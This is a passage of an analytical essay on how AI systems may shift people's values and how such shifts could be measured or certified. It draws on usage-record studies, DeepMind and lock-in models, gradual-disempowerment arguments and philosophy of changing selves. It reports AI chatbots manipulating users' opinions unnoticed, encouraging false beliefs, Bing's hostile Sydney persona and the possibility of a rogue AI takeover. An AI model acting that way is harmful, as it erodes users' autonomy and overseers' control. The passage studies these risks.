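Some users seem to have come to care about the AI itself. About 1 conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment. Some users had given the AI a name and an anniversary date, called it their husband or wife, and kept files meant to preserve its identity between conversations. This could be the beginning of moral concern for a new kind of being, or these users may mainly fear being lonely without their companion. Loving one AI also need not mean caring about others, just as liking a Muslim teammate need not mean caring about Muslims in general.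 To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to ask such users whether AI systems they have never talked to also deserve consideration, and ask people who do not use AI the same question.

### What ratings and regret miss

People's opinions of an AI are a poor guide to whether it has influenced them. In Rahman's trial, participants rated their model on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. Together these explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which could be due to chance. Teng's participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the manipulation, but they did not ask whether anyone had noticed it, and people could have found the neutral chatbot convincing about cats and dogs. The ratings show only that they could not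 be used to tell which chatbot was trying to change people's minds.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the rest. Developers use human feedback to train their models, so these ratings could encourage risky answers. However, when the researchers tested one model that scores answers for training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers.

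Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or made judgements that did not fit those values. The choice of signs partly explains this, because one of them was regret, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

In the main sample, the clearest regret came from people who had sent messages Claude drafted for them, often to partners or relatives. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs of such regretted or out-of-character actions in 0.018% of conversations. They found no value judgement in the main sample that had demonstrably become distorted, but they could detect one only if the user revealed it in the same conversation.

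Regret of this kind suggests that a person's values have survived, because she is judging the message by them. Someone whose values had changed might see nothing to regret. False beliefs may be a similar case, since most users who adopted them with Claude's encouragement continued to hold them. An issuer who counted complaints would find many of the people who had briefly acted out of character but miss most of those whom the AI had permanently changed.

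### The missing baseline

An AI's influence on someone's values is the difference between how those values develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. Usage records cover only what happens with the AI. Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI whether to leave their partners, and 400 of them leave. The conversations could look the same whether 300, 400 or 500 would have left without the AI. If 300 would have, the AI's net effect was 100 more separations, and if 500 would have, it was 100 fewer. If 400 would have, the total did not change, although the AI may have changed who left.

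Without an AI, people would usually take such questions to friends, priests or advice columns, as they always have, rather than reflect on them alone. A friend may be quicker than Claude to call someone's partner toxic. The rate of severe cases, 1 in 2,100, might therefore be higher or lower than it would have been if these users had sought advice elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not compare a person's values in January with her values in June.

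Trends in the records have the same weakness. Among the conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it. But new models came out during that year, users may have grown more willing to confide in an AI, and different people may have been leaving feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes. (Over longer periods, people's values and AI systems may also shape each other, which a single year of records can hardly show.)

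Anthropic suggests user interviews, studies across several conversations and randomised trials as next steps. One such trial could measure the values of consenting users, then randomly assign them to the usual Claude or to a version that asks users what matters to them before it judges anyone. Researchers outside the company would question both groups again a year later, using new cases. This would show how much the choice of version affects users' values. To measure the effect of using an AI at all, the trial would need a third group who agreed not to ask AI personal questions for the year.

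Such a group will become harder to find and less informative as more people use AI. Its members could keep their promise and still get advice from friends, teachers and managers who had asked a chatbot first. Researchers would then have no unaffected comparison group, as with the Supreme Court's marriage ruling.

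## Models and forecasts: how more capable AI could change the way values form

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including persuasion and designing institutions. Trials and usage records cover only existing AI systems, so evidence about how a superintelligence would affect values has to come from simulation and argument. A simulation's results are no more reliable than its assumptions, but it can show a certifier which quantities would need measuring.

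### An assistant that remembers its user as she was

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model people who rely on personal AI assistants while the world around them changes. The simplest version has one person and one assistant. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in present conditions. E drifts as those conditions change. Two equations describe how V and M move:

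rate of change of V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

rate of change of M = λ × (V − M)

The person learns from experience, which pulls V towards E at rate w. The assistant updates its record at rate λ. Its advice follows that record, so it pulls her values back towards M at rate α. The rate α measures how strongly the assistant's conversation pulls on her values. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", which is a confusing name because the assistant in their model carries out her instructions faithfully whatever α is.

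Suppose E moves at a constant speed v. After a while V and M move at that speed too, some distance behind. The record can do so only if λ × (V − M) = v, so it trails the person by v/λ. The assistant therefore holds her back by αv/λ at every step. Her own learning has to make up for this as well as keep pace with the drift, so w × (E − V) = v + αv/λ. Dividing by w gives her lag:

E − V = v × (α + λ) / (λw)

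The table uses the model's default of w = 0.05. A lag of 40 steps means the person's values would have suited the conditions of 40 steps ago. The last column, calculated from the same equations, shows how long her values would take to adjust to half of a single sudden shift in E.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed of its updating (λ) | Lag behind a steady drift | Time to make up half of a sudden shift |
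|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 27 steps |

A strong pull multiplies the lag by six, and faster updating removes most of the increase. Tomašev and colleagues chose the settings rather than measuring them, and a time step could be a day or a year, so these numbers are not forecasts.

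The person may not notice that she is falling behind. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as its record matches their values, and the distance between her values and the record is v/λ, whatever the value of α. With the default settings and a drift of 0.002 per step, the chance that she uses the assistant is 99.8% whether she lags by 40 steps or 120. An issuer who tested only how well an assistant understood its users would also miss the difference between those two lags.

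Tomašev and colleagues describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after a sudden shift, but their simulation ended 120 steps after the shift. Under the basic model's two equations, about 37% of the gap would remain at that point, and it would keep shrinking. Their proof shows that such displacements always fade, so the model predicts delay rather than lasting lock-in.

The extensions to the model are more worrying. In one, the assistant also filters what the person learns about the world. With α and λ both at 0.1, her lag rises from 40 steps to 90 if half of her picture of the world comes from the assistant's record, and to 490 if nine tenths does. If all of it does, she stops following E.

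Another extension lets institutions follow people's values, so institutions change more slowly when people do. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience, society moves at half the speed that outside forces alone would set. An assistant with α = 0.1 reduces the speed to a third of what outside forces alone would set, and one with α = 0.5 reduces it to a seventh.

Developers also train models on their own principles, which can permanently shift people's values. Suppose two groups that never meet would settle at +1 and −1 on some scale on their own, but their assistants give a neutral position set by the developer as much weight as the user's own values. With α and λ at 0.1, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 instead.

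All these results assume that people's values should be at E. If society drifts towards tolerating torture, it may be better for a person to lag 120 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues concede that holding on to older preferences could guard people against harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights protections.

The assistant's pull holds a person back when the equations include E, but it helps her when E is removed. Her values then have nothing to track, and random changes in them accumulate. Each random change shifts her long-run values by its full size if she has no assistant, by half of it if α is 0.1, and by a sixth if α is 0.5. Whether the pull is a fault therefore depends on whether the changes it resists are worth making, which is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

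As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the assistant weaken its pull when its user is far from E, which they admit would require a substitute measure of E. Somebody would still have to decide where people's values ought to go. If developers used prevailing opinion as the measure, assistants would give dissenters the least support for the values they already hold.

### A loop of borrowed confidence

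A different mechanism could produce real lock-in, at least of beliefs. Chatbots learn opinions from people and repeat them. Users take the answers as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the chatbot learns from these more confident opinions. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that this loop will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that are hard to correct.

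In one mathematical model, n people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person receives imperfect evidence and consults the AI, but does not talk to the others. The AI gives weight a to each person's belief, and each person gives weight b to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each time opinions travel from people to the AI and back, the confidence that people have borrowed from each other is multiplied by n × a × b.

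If that product is below 1, the feedback fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the confidence people take from one another grows exponentially, while real evidence builds up only at a steady rate. The group then becomes certain of a wrong answer, and new evidence cannot change its mind. With 100 people, weights of 0.11 are enough to cause this, because 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 is 1.21. In larger groups, less trust is enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

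The proof shows that the group misses the truth, but not by how much. It also concerns a quantity that has a true value. The question of whether security matters more than freedom does not obviously have a true answer, so the result applies to values only by analogy. The proof does not show that people would become sure of a ranking of values because they keep hearing it, though they might.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people, each with an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that had formed its view by reading all of theirs. Over many rounds, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale on all four topics, even when its average had started close to the middle. But the same model simulated everyone, including the authority, and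 nobody received new evidence, so the convergence may partly reflect the model's own tendencies.

Qiu and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards when each of three updated versions came into use. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two did so clearly.

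Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot is also an indirect sign of what they value. Someone who has settled a question about religion may stop asking about it, and someone who finds the new version better at writing essays may use it for different topics. An issuer could not conclude from these records that anyone's values had become fixed.

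### Lock-in through institutions

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that several events fairly likely within our lifetimes could fix the course of the future for an extremely long time. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to modify themselves. He is "not very confident" that these things will happen.

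Rulers have often tried to make a society's values permanent. They failed partly because officials reinterpreted their instructions, heirs disagreed with them, and the rulers died. An AI system could weaken these obstacles. It could store a detailed record of what a constitution's drafters meant, correct errors by comparing copies kept in different places, and apply the record to every new case. Heirs would not replace rulers who were immortal, and if everyone were immortal, younger generations would no longer replace older ones.

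A society like this would be very easy to certify as stable, and the certificate would be accurate even if the society's values were terrible. Those values would meet the strictest definition of stability, which is no change at all, and an issuer could check them year after year.

Protecting a society against lock-in may require powers that could also cause it. According to the critical review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill wants a central power that can stop change for a while and limit competition between values. A body with that much power might also make the pause permanent. The review adds that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though that would not help people living under it before then.

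### Culture that no longer depends on people

Values could also escape people's control without any ruler wanting this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats beliefs, customs, values and art as competing to spread. Until now they have all needed people to carry them, so a custom that badly harmed the communities practising it tended to disappear when those communities failed. This gave people some protection, which the paper admits was far from perfect.

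AI systems could remove much of this protection by writing the stories, choosing who sees them, and making up part of the audience. An ideology could then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took years to become wary of spam and social media addiction, and they would have less time to learn about a constant supply of new and more effective appeals.

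Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then easily imitate Sydney. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case is weak evidence that culture can spread without them.

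People might accept such a change willingly. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and avoiding AI becomes hard once friends and colleagues depend on it. Human culture could even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them.

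In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people would not recognise such a loss. They notice when they can't find work, but they judge their culture by preferences it has formed in them. If AI gradually changed those preferences, people would see only that they wanted different things. Sahoo concludes that consumer boycotts and elections are inadequate safeguards, and that regulators must act before AI systems come into wide use.

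The worry is reasonable, since people's ratings of a chatbot are already a poor guide to whether it has influenced them. But Sahoo overstates how hard cultural change is to notice. Older people remember how things were, foreigners notice what locals take for granted, and surveys record past attitudes. The argument is also hard to test, because a lack of complaints could mean that people are captured or that they are content.

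Sahoo therefore proposes measuring who makes culture instead of asking people whether they like it. One index would combine the share of popular works created mainly by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and the diversity of what AI produces. If any of these measures fell by more than a set number of points within a year, a review would begin. An issuer could check the index without judging anyone's values. However, a decline just below the yearly limit could continue for decades without a review, just as Hanne's values drifted a little at a time.

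### Changing people's surroundings

A more capable AI system could run a person's school, draft the laws she lives under, decide what work remains for her and provide most of her companionship. It would then control the conditions in which her values form. Discussions of AI influence often concentrate on persuasion through what a system tells people. The Chinese curriculum and the Argentine land titles suggest how much control over the conditions of people's lives could matter, and in the Argentine case nobody had set out to persuade anyone.

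Suppose an AI system never discusses values with anyone but manages a region's economy so well that people no longer need their neighbours' help. Children there have few chances to look after others, and twenty years later they rank benevolence lower than their parents did. A certificate stating that the system does not try to persuade people would be true throughout. A trial comparing users with non-users might also find nothing, because both groups grew up in the same region.

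Such a change could happen without anyone intending it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described three frightening possibilities at a Federal Reserve event. He said people were working to prevent the first two, misuse by a bad actor and a takeover by a rogue AI. In the third, society comes to rely on AI systems it can't understand and veers in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". A certifier who looked only for manipulative intent would miss this kind of change.

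Some writers on AI alignment add that superintelligence could give people direct ways to change what they want. Existing drugs already reduce appetite, and more capable AI might design drugs that affect ambition, jealousy or the desire for children. It might also enable genetic changes that parents pass on and devices that act directly on the brain. People could adopt these freely, one at a time, with each generation approving the next step, even if the final result would have appalled the first generation.

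An AI system that aimed to give people whatever they wanted would not prevent this, because its goal would change as their wants changed. Values settle in the DeepMind equations because the equations tie them to outside conditions that the assistant doesn't control. If AI systems also shape those conditions, nobody knows whether values would settle, swing back and forth or keep drifting. This is a good reason to doubt long-term forecasts of values in either direction.

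### What the same abilities could repair

More capable AI might also help people consider a wider range of ideas and undo earlier manipulation. It could give a woman raised in a closed sect the arguments and histories that her elders kept from her, and help her find people who had left. It could check an advertiser's claims before she acted on them. An assistant with a long record of her values could show her how much they had changed and ask whether she had meant them to, without pressing her to change them back.

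Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some ChatGPT users' ideas became more varied because they were making better use of a versatile tool. They also point out that people can check facts, and that some AI abilities do not come from human opinion. Both would work against the loop in which people and AI become more confident by relying on each other's opinions.

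These examples show that greater capability need not narrow people's values, but not that it will widen them. A system able to free someone from a sect could also recruit her into one. Capability tests alone would not let an issuer predict which effect a system will have. The issuer would also need to know who sets the system's aims, whether users can consult a rival system, and whether that rival learned from the same sources.

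### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give superintelligent systems. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. She also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over "life-critical" decisions to AI. Supporters use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that if the cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

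Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering free will. Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

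Amodei's distinction helps to show who is in charge, but not which AI systems shape people's values. Driving a car, bringing up a child and supervising a student are all tasks. An AI that drives a car probably has little effect on the passenger's values, but one that brings up a child or supervises a student can affect what that person cares about for life. According to Mills, Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI systems might come to lead research projects and direct the people working on them. A young scientist on such a project could learn from an AI what counts as honest work, even in a country governed entirely by humans.

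Amodei also argues that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Voters could then reject an AI system they disliked. But if AI systems had taught those voters and kept them company since childhood, a vote in favour would be weak evidence that the systems had not influenced the voters' values.

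## Philosophical argument: which self may judge the change

Whether a person's values have changed for the better may depend on whether she judges by her old values or her new ones. A certificate could avoid this question by only counting reversed pairs of values, but it would then treat losing a prejudice the same as acquiring one. To distinguish the two, an issuer needs a standpoint, a set of values by which to judge a change good or bad.

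The obvious standard for judging a change in someone's values is that person's own values. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, argues that whether someone acted prudently depends on his own concept of the good, so an observer who calls him prudent is not making a value judgement. But Bricker adds that people's values keep changing throughout their lives. A person therefore has several standpoints over a lifetime, and they can conflict.

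### The nobleman and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says, and if he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

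Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception for clouded judgement. If a smoker has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, his begging does not release you. But the older nobleman's judgement is not clouded. If his wife still has an obligation, Parfit reasons, she must in some sense owe it to somebody else.

Parfit thinks that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection through memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These connections can be stronger or weaker, so one life can contain a series of selves, much as English history contains a medieval and a post-imperial England. The wife may believe that the young man she married no longer exists and that only he could release her from her promise. Parfit claims only that his view makes this belief more plausible.

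If she refuses, the older man loses an estate because of a decision he now rejects, but if she agrees, she betrays the young man, who asked for her promise in case he changed his mind. In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that Parfit's principles also count against the young man. If one self cannot bind another, he had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her.

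Parfit's paper offers the beginning of a reply in its suggestion that later selves may inherit commitments, as people perhaps inherit those of their parents. The older man would then have to honour the gift. But he might also inherit the right to cancel a promise made to his younger self, so this doesn't clearly settle the matter in the young man's favour.

The case is also persuasive in large part because the young man's plan helps the peasants. Suppose he had instead planned to evict them, and had made his wife promise not to let him cancel the plan if he grew kinder. Few people would want her to keep that promise, although his earlier and later selves are related in the same way. Readers who side with the young socialist may therefore be judging by their own values rather than by any rule about earlier and later selves, and an issuer of certificates could easily do the same.

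Dividing a life into selves would also make a certificate of stable values odd. If a large enough change produces a new self, the person named in the certificate would cease to exist just when her values no longer met its terms.

AI systems may soon have to choose between a person's earlier and later wishes, as the wife does, and as doctors and courts already do with advance directives and self-binding contracts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

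### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

The young nobleman had a fair idea of the man he might become, but the philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in people who lack such an idea. As Ammann summarises her account, a transformative experience changes a person fundamentally and permanently, often including their values, in ways they can hardly imagine beforehand. Examples include becoming a parent and being immersed in a completely new culture. A woman without children can read about sleepless nights, but she cannot know what loving her own child will be like, or whether she will endorse the outlook it gives her. Whether she agrees to the change or declines it, she is deciding about something she cannot yet evaluate.

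One objection is that people choose under uncertainty all the time. A prospective parent could list the outlooks she might end up with, use parents' reports to estimate the probability of each, and choose accordingly. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, builds uncertainty about future values into his theory in this way. Paul's defenders can reply that she can learn from the reports how many parents are content, but not what they have come to care about. Those parents are also judging by values that parenthood gave them, so if she relies on the numbers alone, she lets strangers decide what she should care about.

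The reply shows what the numbers leave out, but it could still be rational for her to use them, since they may be the best evidence she can get. For a new kind of AI system, that evidence doesn't exist yet, because nobody has lived with one for twenty years.

Agnes Callard's account of aspiration concerns people who have some idea of the value they are moving towards. Ammann's example is someone who wants to learn to appreciate haute cuisine. She cannot yet taste what experts taste, but she has what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Callard calls her reasons for learning proleptic, because they rest on a value she does not yet fully grasp. She can act on them rationally, and if she succeeds, she will have guided herself to the new value. On this account, neither the earlier nor the later self has to judge the change alone, because the learner can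 check as she goes whether the value is becoming clearer.

A recruit to a sect could describe her progress in the same words. She too senses a good she cannot yet explain, trusts her teachers, and finds the good clearer every month. Her growing conviction does not show that the good is real. Callard's account offers an answer, since aspirants guide themselves, and a recruit whose teachers control what she reads is not guiding herself. This separates the extreme cases but helps less with ordinary students, who all depend on their teachers to some extent, or with someone whose AI tutor chooses every exercise and also tells her how well she is doing.

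### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he knew that being a parent might change what he valued. He proposes treating a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times, and averaging their ratings of each option. If she knows where each option leads and ignores her past selves, the rule is:

value of an option = w × present self's rating + (1 − w) × rating by the self that the option produces

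w is the weight she gives her present self. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she does the calculation for each possible outcome and weights the results by probability. In the following example, she prefers option A now but would come to dislike it, while she would come to like option B more.

| | Present self's rating | Rating by the self it produces | Value if w = 0.7 | Value if w = 0.3 |
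|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Option B | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The options tie when w is about 0.54. Above that she should choose A, and below it B.

The ratings can be averaged only if all the selves use the same scale. Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging some temperatures in Celsius with others in Fahrenheit. If the self that B produces rates everything twice as high as the others would, its 9 equals a 4.5 on their scale. A then wins by 4.40 to 4.35, even when w is 0.3.

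Pettigrew also accepts that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely someone describes the possible outcomes. His remedy is to include in the description everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. But a transformative experience may lead a person to care about things that had never occurred to her, so she might not be able to write the full description beforehand.

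Pettigrew lets the person making the decision set the weights. He finds few limits that rationality places on her choice, and thinks those he does find are closer to moral requirements. He suggests that she might give more weight to selves who share her memories or values, or who made sacrifices for her. Those sacrifices can be a reason to give weight to past selves. In one of his examples, a woman spent years preparing for a life in music, but two weeks ago came to care much more about physics. She would not have her university place without her earlier selves' work, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight.

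Giving less weight to selves with distant values offers some protection against fanaticism. Suppose the scale has no upper limit, and an AI system could turn the woman in the table into someone who rated B at 20. With w at 0.7, B's weighted score would rise to 8.8, above A's. If she cut the fanatical self's weight from 0.3 to 0.1, B's score would fall to 5.6. But a bigot who followed the same rule would give little weight to the tolerant person he might become.

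How far to defer to one's later self is itself a value judgment, which can change. Suppose the present self wants w to be 0.7, and the self that B produces thinks it should have been 0.3. Averaging their answers gives 0.5, and B wins by 6.5 to 6. But averaging counts the two opinions equally, and the selves could disagree about whether to do that.

Pettigrew's answer is reasonable for someone choosing her own career, since only her present self can make the choice. It does not suit certification, where an issuer would set the weights for other people. An AI company paying for the certificate would also benefit from weights that favoured the selves its product tends to create.

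### Letting each self judge the life it leads

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while she is living it, not by selves who do not lead it. In the example above, the later self who lives A rates it 2 and the one who lives B rates it 9, so his approach would favour B, however strongly the person prefers A now.

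Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, shows why this matters with a set of ratings in which positive numbers mean liking a life and negative numbers mean disliking it. Applied to marriage, one of his examples looks like this:

| | Her rating of single life | Her rating of married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

In one example, a woman will prefer single life whether or not she marries, so single life seems better for her. Yet she would be indifferent to her life if she stayed single (0) and would like it if she married (6). Bykvist compares these two scores and concludes that marriage is better for her. A certificate issuer would get opposite results from asking people whether they would rather have lived differently and from asking whether they like the life they have.

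Asking what the woman would want if she were fully informed may not spare the issuer from choosing between selves. Bykvist argues that information does not remove differences of character, so a fully informed single self and a fully informed married self could still disagree. If the issuer defined the ideal self as wanting only what is objectively good, it would be judging by its own view of the good, and the woman's wants would not affect the judgment.

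In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (2022), Bykvist applies the same idea to different periods of one life, so that each period is as good for a person as she finds it at the time. This makes it possible to compare the periods before and after a transformative experience, even if neither self can imagine the other's life. But the comparison is only possible after she has lived through both.

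Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that it is arbitrary to ignore a young person's wishes about her later life if she really has them. She suspects that Bykvist's rule seems right because people think of preferences like a taste for grapes. Someone who loves grapes now does not care whether her older self, who will dislike them, gets any, but the nobleman does care what his older self does with the land. Moreno notes that Bykvist concedes that such wishes may affect the value of a life as a whole, though not how well any one period goes. That gives the young nobleman's ideals some standing, but someone must then weigh them against the older man's contentment.

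Bykvist's rule would also give the highest rating to an AI system that made people love whatever life it gave them. He excludes such cases by assuming that all the attitudes he compares are equally informed, rational and autonomous. An issuer cannot assume this, because it would have to check for manipulation and adaptive preferences (wants that people have adjusted to what they can get).

### Approval before and approval after

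Approval before a change is evidence that the change fits the values a person already has. The change itself cannot have produced the approval, although the AI system that proposed it may have. But the person may not understand what she is approving, and the "end of history" experiments suggest that she will underestimate how much she is going to change. Her refusal would have the same weakness. The young nobleman rejected his later outlook in advance, yet he may have come to it simply by getting older.

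Someone who approves of a change afterwards knows what the new life is like, but the change may have caused the approval. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a woman has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have produced a different child. Her future gladness is a poor reason to conceive now, because she would be equally glad of a child she had later. Regret can be just as uninformative. Another of Pettigrew's characters will regret her novel if she writes it, because writing it will raise her standards, and will regret not writing it if she doesn't.

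An issuer could test whether later approval distinguishes one change from another. Suppose it randomly assigned people to two versions of an AI system, one that led them to value achievement more and one that led them to value benevolence more. If 90% of each group approved of their change a year later, this would show that people get used to their new values, but not which change was better for them.

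The issuer would also have to decide whether a later opinion expressed the person's values. Pettigrew discusses a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. He thinks this man has kept his old values and is only tempted to act against them. He contrasts the atheist with a woman who finds God after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and happens to be dying soon afterwards. Her request for a priest expresses what she now values. The distinction is sensible, but an issuer could misuse it by dismissing every unwelcome opinion as temptation.

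Approval both before and after a change is stronger evidence than either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. But a person who approves both times may still have been deceived. A man might join a sect because a recruiter lied to him about it, and later approve of having joined because the sect has taught him to. An issuer who asked only for his opinion would never learn about the lie.

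## Telling acceptable from unacceptable changes of values

The recruiter's lie is a reason to object to the man's change of values even if life in the sect suits him. Many philosophers judge changes of values by how they came about. Others ask whether the person would approve of the change if she knew more, or whether it brings her closer to the moral truth. An issuer who wanted to allow some changes and forbid others would need a criterion like these, and three invented people show how much the verdict depends on which one the issuer chooses.

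Ines grows up in a strict religious family. At university she argues with teachers and friends for three years, and comes to rank self-direction above tradition. Viktor spends fifteen years in a prison where guards reward obedience and punish initiative. He comes to love following orders and turns down early release. Tom asks an AI system for advice every evening. Its maker trained it on users' ratings, which unintentionally made it respond a little more warmly to his work plans than to his family plans. After two years he ranks achievement above benevolence. He has not noticed the change, and he likes his life.

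### The history of the change

The political theorist Jon Elster illustrates adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adjust their wants unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable. An issuer who looked only at whether people got what they wanted would conclude that the fox lost nothing. Viktor's prison would also pass this test, and its result would improve the more thoroughly it broke him.

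Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants. A Stoic who trains himself not to care about luxury may end up wanting as little as the fox, but he does so on purpose. Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox might still think identical grapes within his reach are worth having. An issuer could look for such conflicts by asking Viktor whether he would want his daughter to live by other people's orders. But a harsh enough prison might change that answer too, so coherence can result from thorough indoctrination as well as careful thought.

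Another proposal is that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because the influence behind them works only while the person is unaware of it. If the fox realised that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing they were sour. But if Tom found out that the AI had influenced him, he might decide that he had been neglecting his career and keep his new priorities. Unnoticed influence is also extremely common. Most people cannot say how they came to love their home town, and few would call that love illegitimate.

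John Christman judges a value by whether the person would have resisted the process that gave it to her if she had paid attention to that process and nothing had impaired her reflection. Alfred Mele uses an example to show that a person's present values cannot settle whether she acquired them acceptably. Ann has become an exceptionally hard-working philosopher through years of thought. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until their dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. The two women would now answer a questionnaire about their values the same way, but Mele holds that only Ann's values are autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise what she values.

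Philosophers who study poverty also worry that people may come to accept deprivation. Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, practical reasoning and some control over one's surroundings. She does not take people's contentment without one of these as evidence that they can do without it. Serene Khader objects to treating deprived people as lacking autonomy, since many have made sensible bargains in bad conditions. For instance, a woman might accept eating last at home because it secures her husband's support. Khader regards a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up in better conditions.

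| Test | Ines | Viktor | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did the person unconsciously stop wanting what was out of reach? | No, her options grew | Probably | No, he could still have spent time with his family |
| Christman: would the person have accepted the process on unimpaired reflection? | Probably | He accepts it now, but prison may have impaired his reflection | Unclear |
| Mele: did the process bypass the person's capacity to assess values? | Mostly not | To a large extent | Partly, since he could weigh each piece of advice but not the overall tilt |
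| Khader: is the value bad for flourishing, formed in bad conditions and likely to change in better ones? | No | Probably | Probably not |

All four tests raise at least some concern about Viktor. Elster's and Khader's tests would probably not flag Tom, because they are designed to detect signs of deprivation and he is comfortable. Christman's and Mele's tests suit his case better, but to apply them an issuer would have to know what the AI did over two years of conversation and how Tom would have reacted to a description of it.

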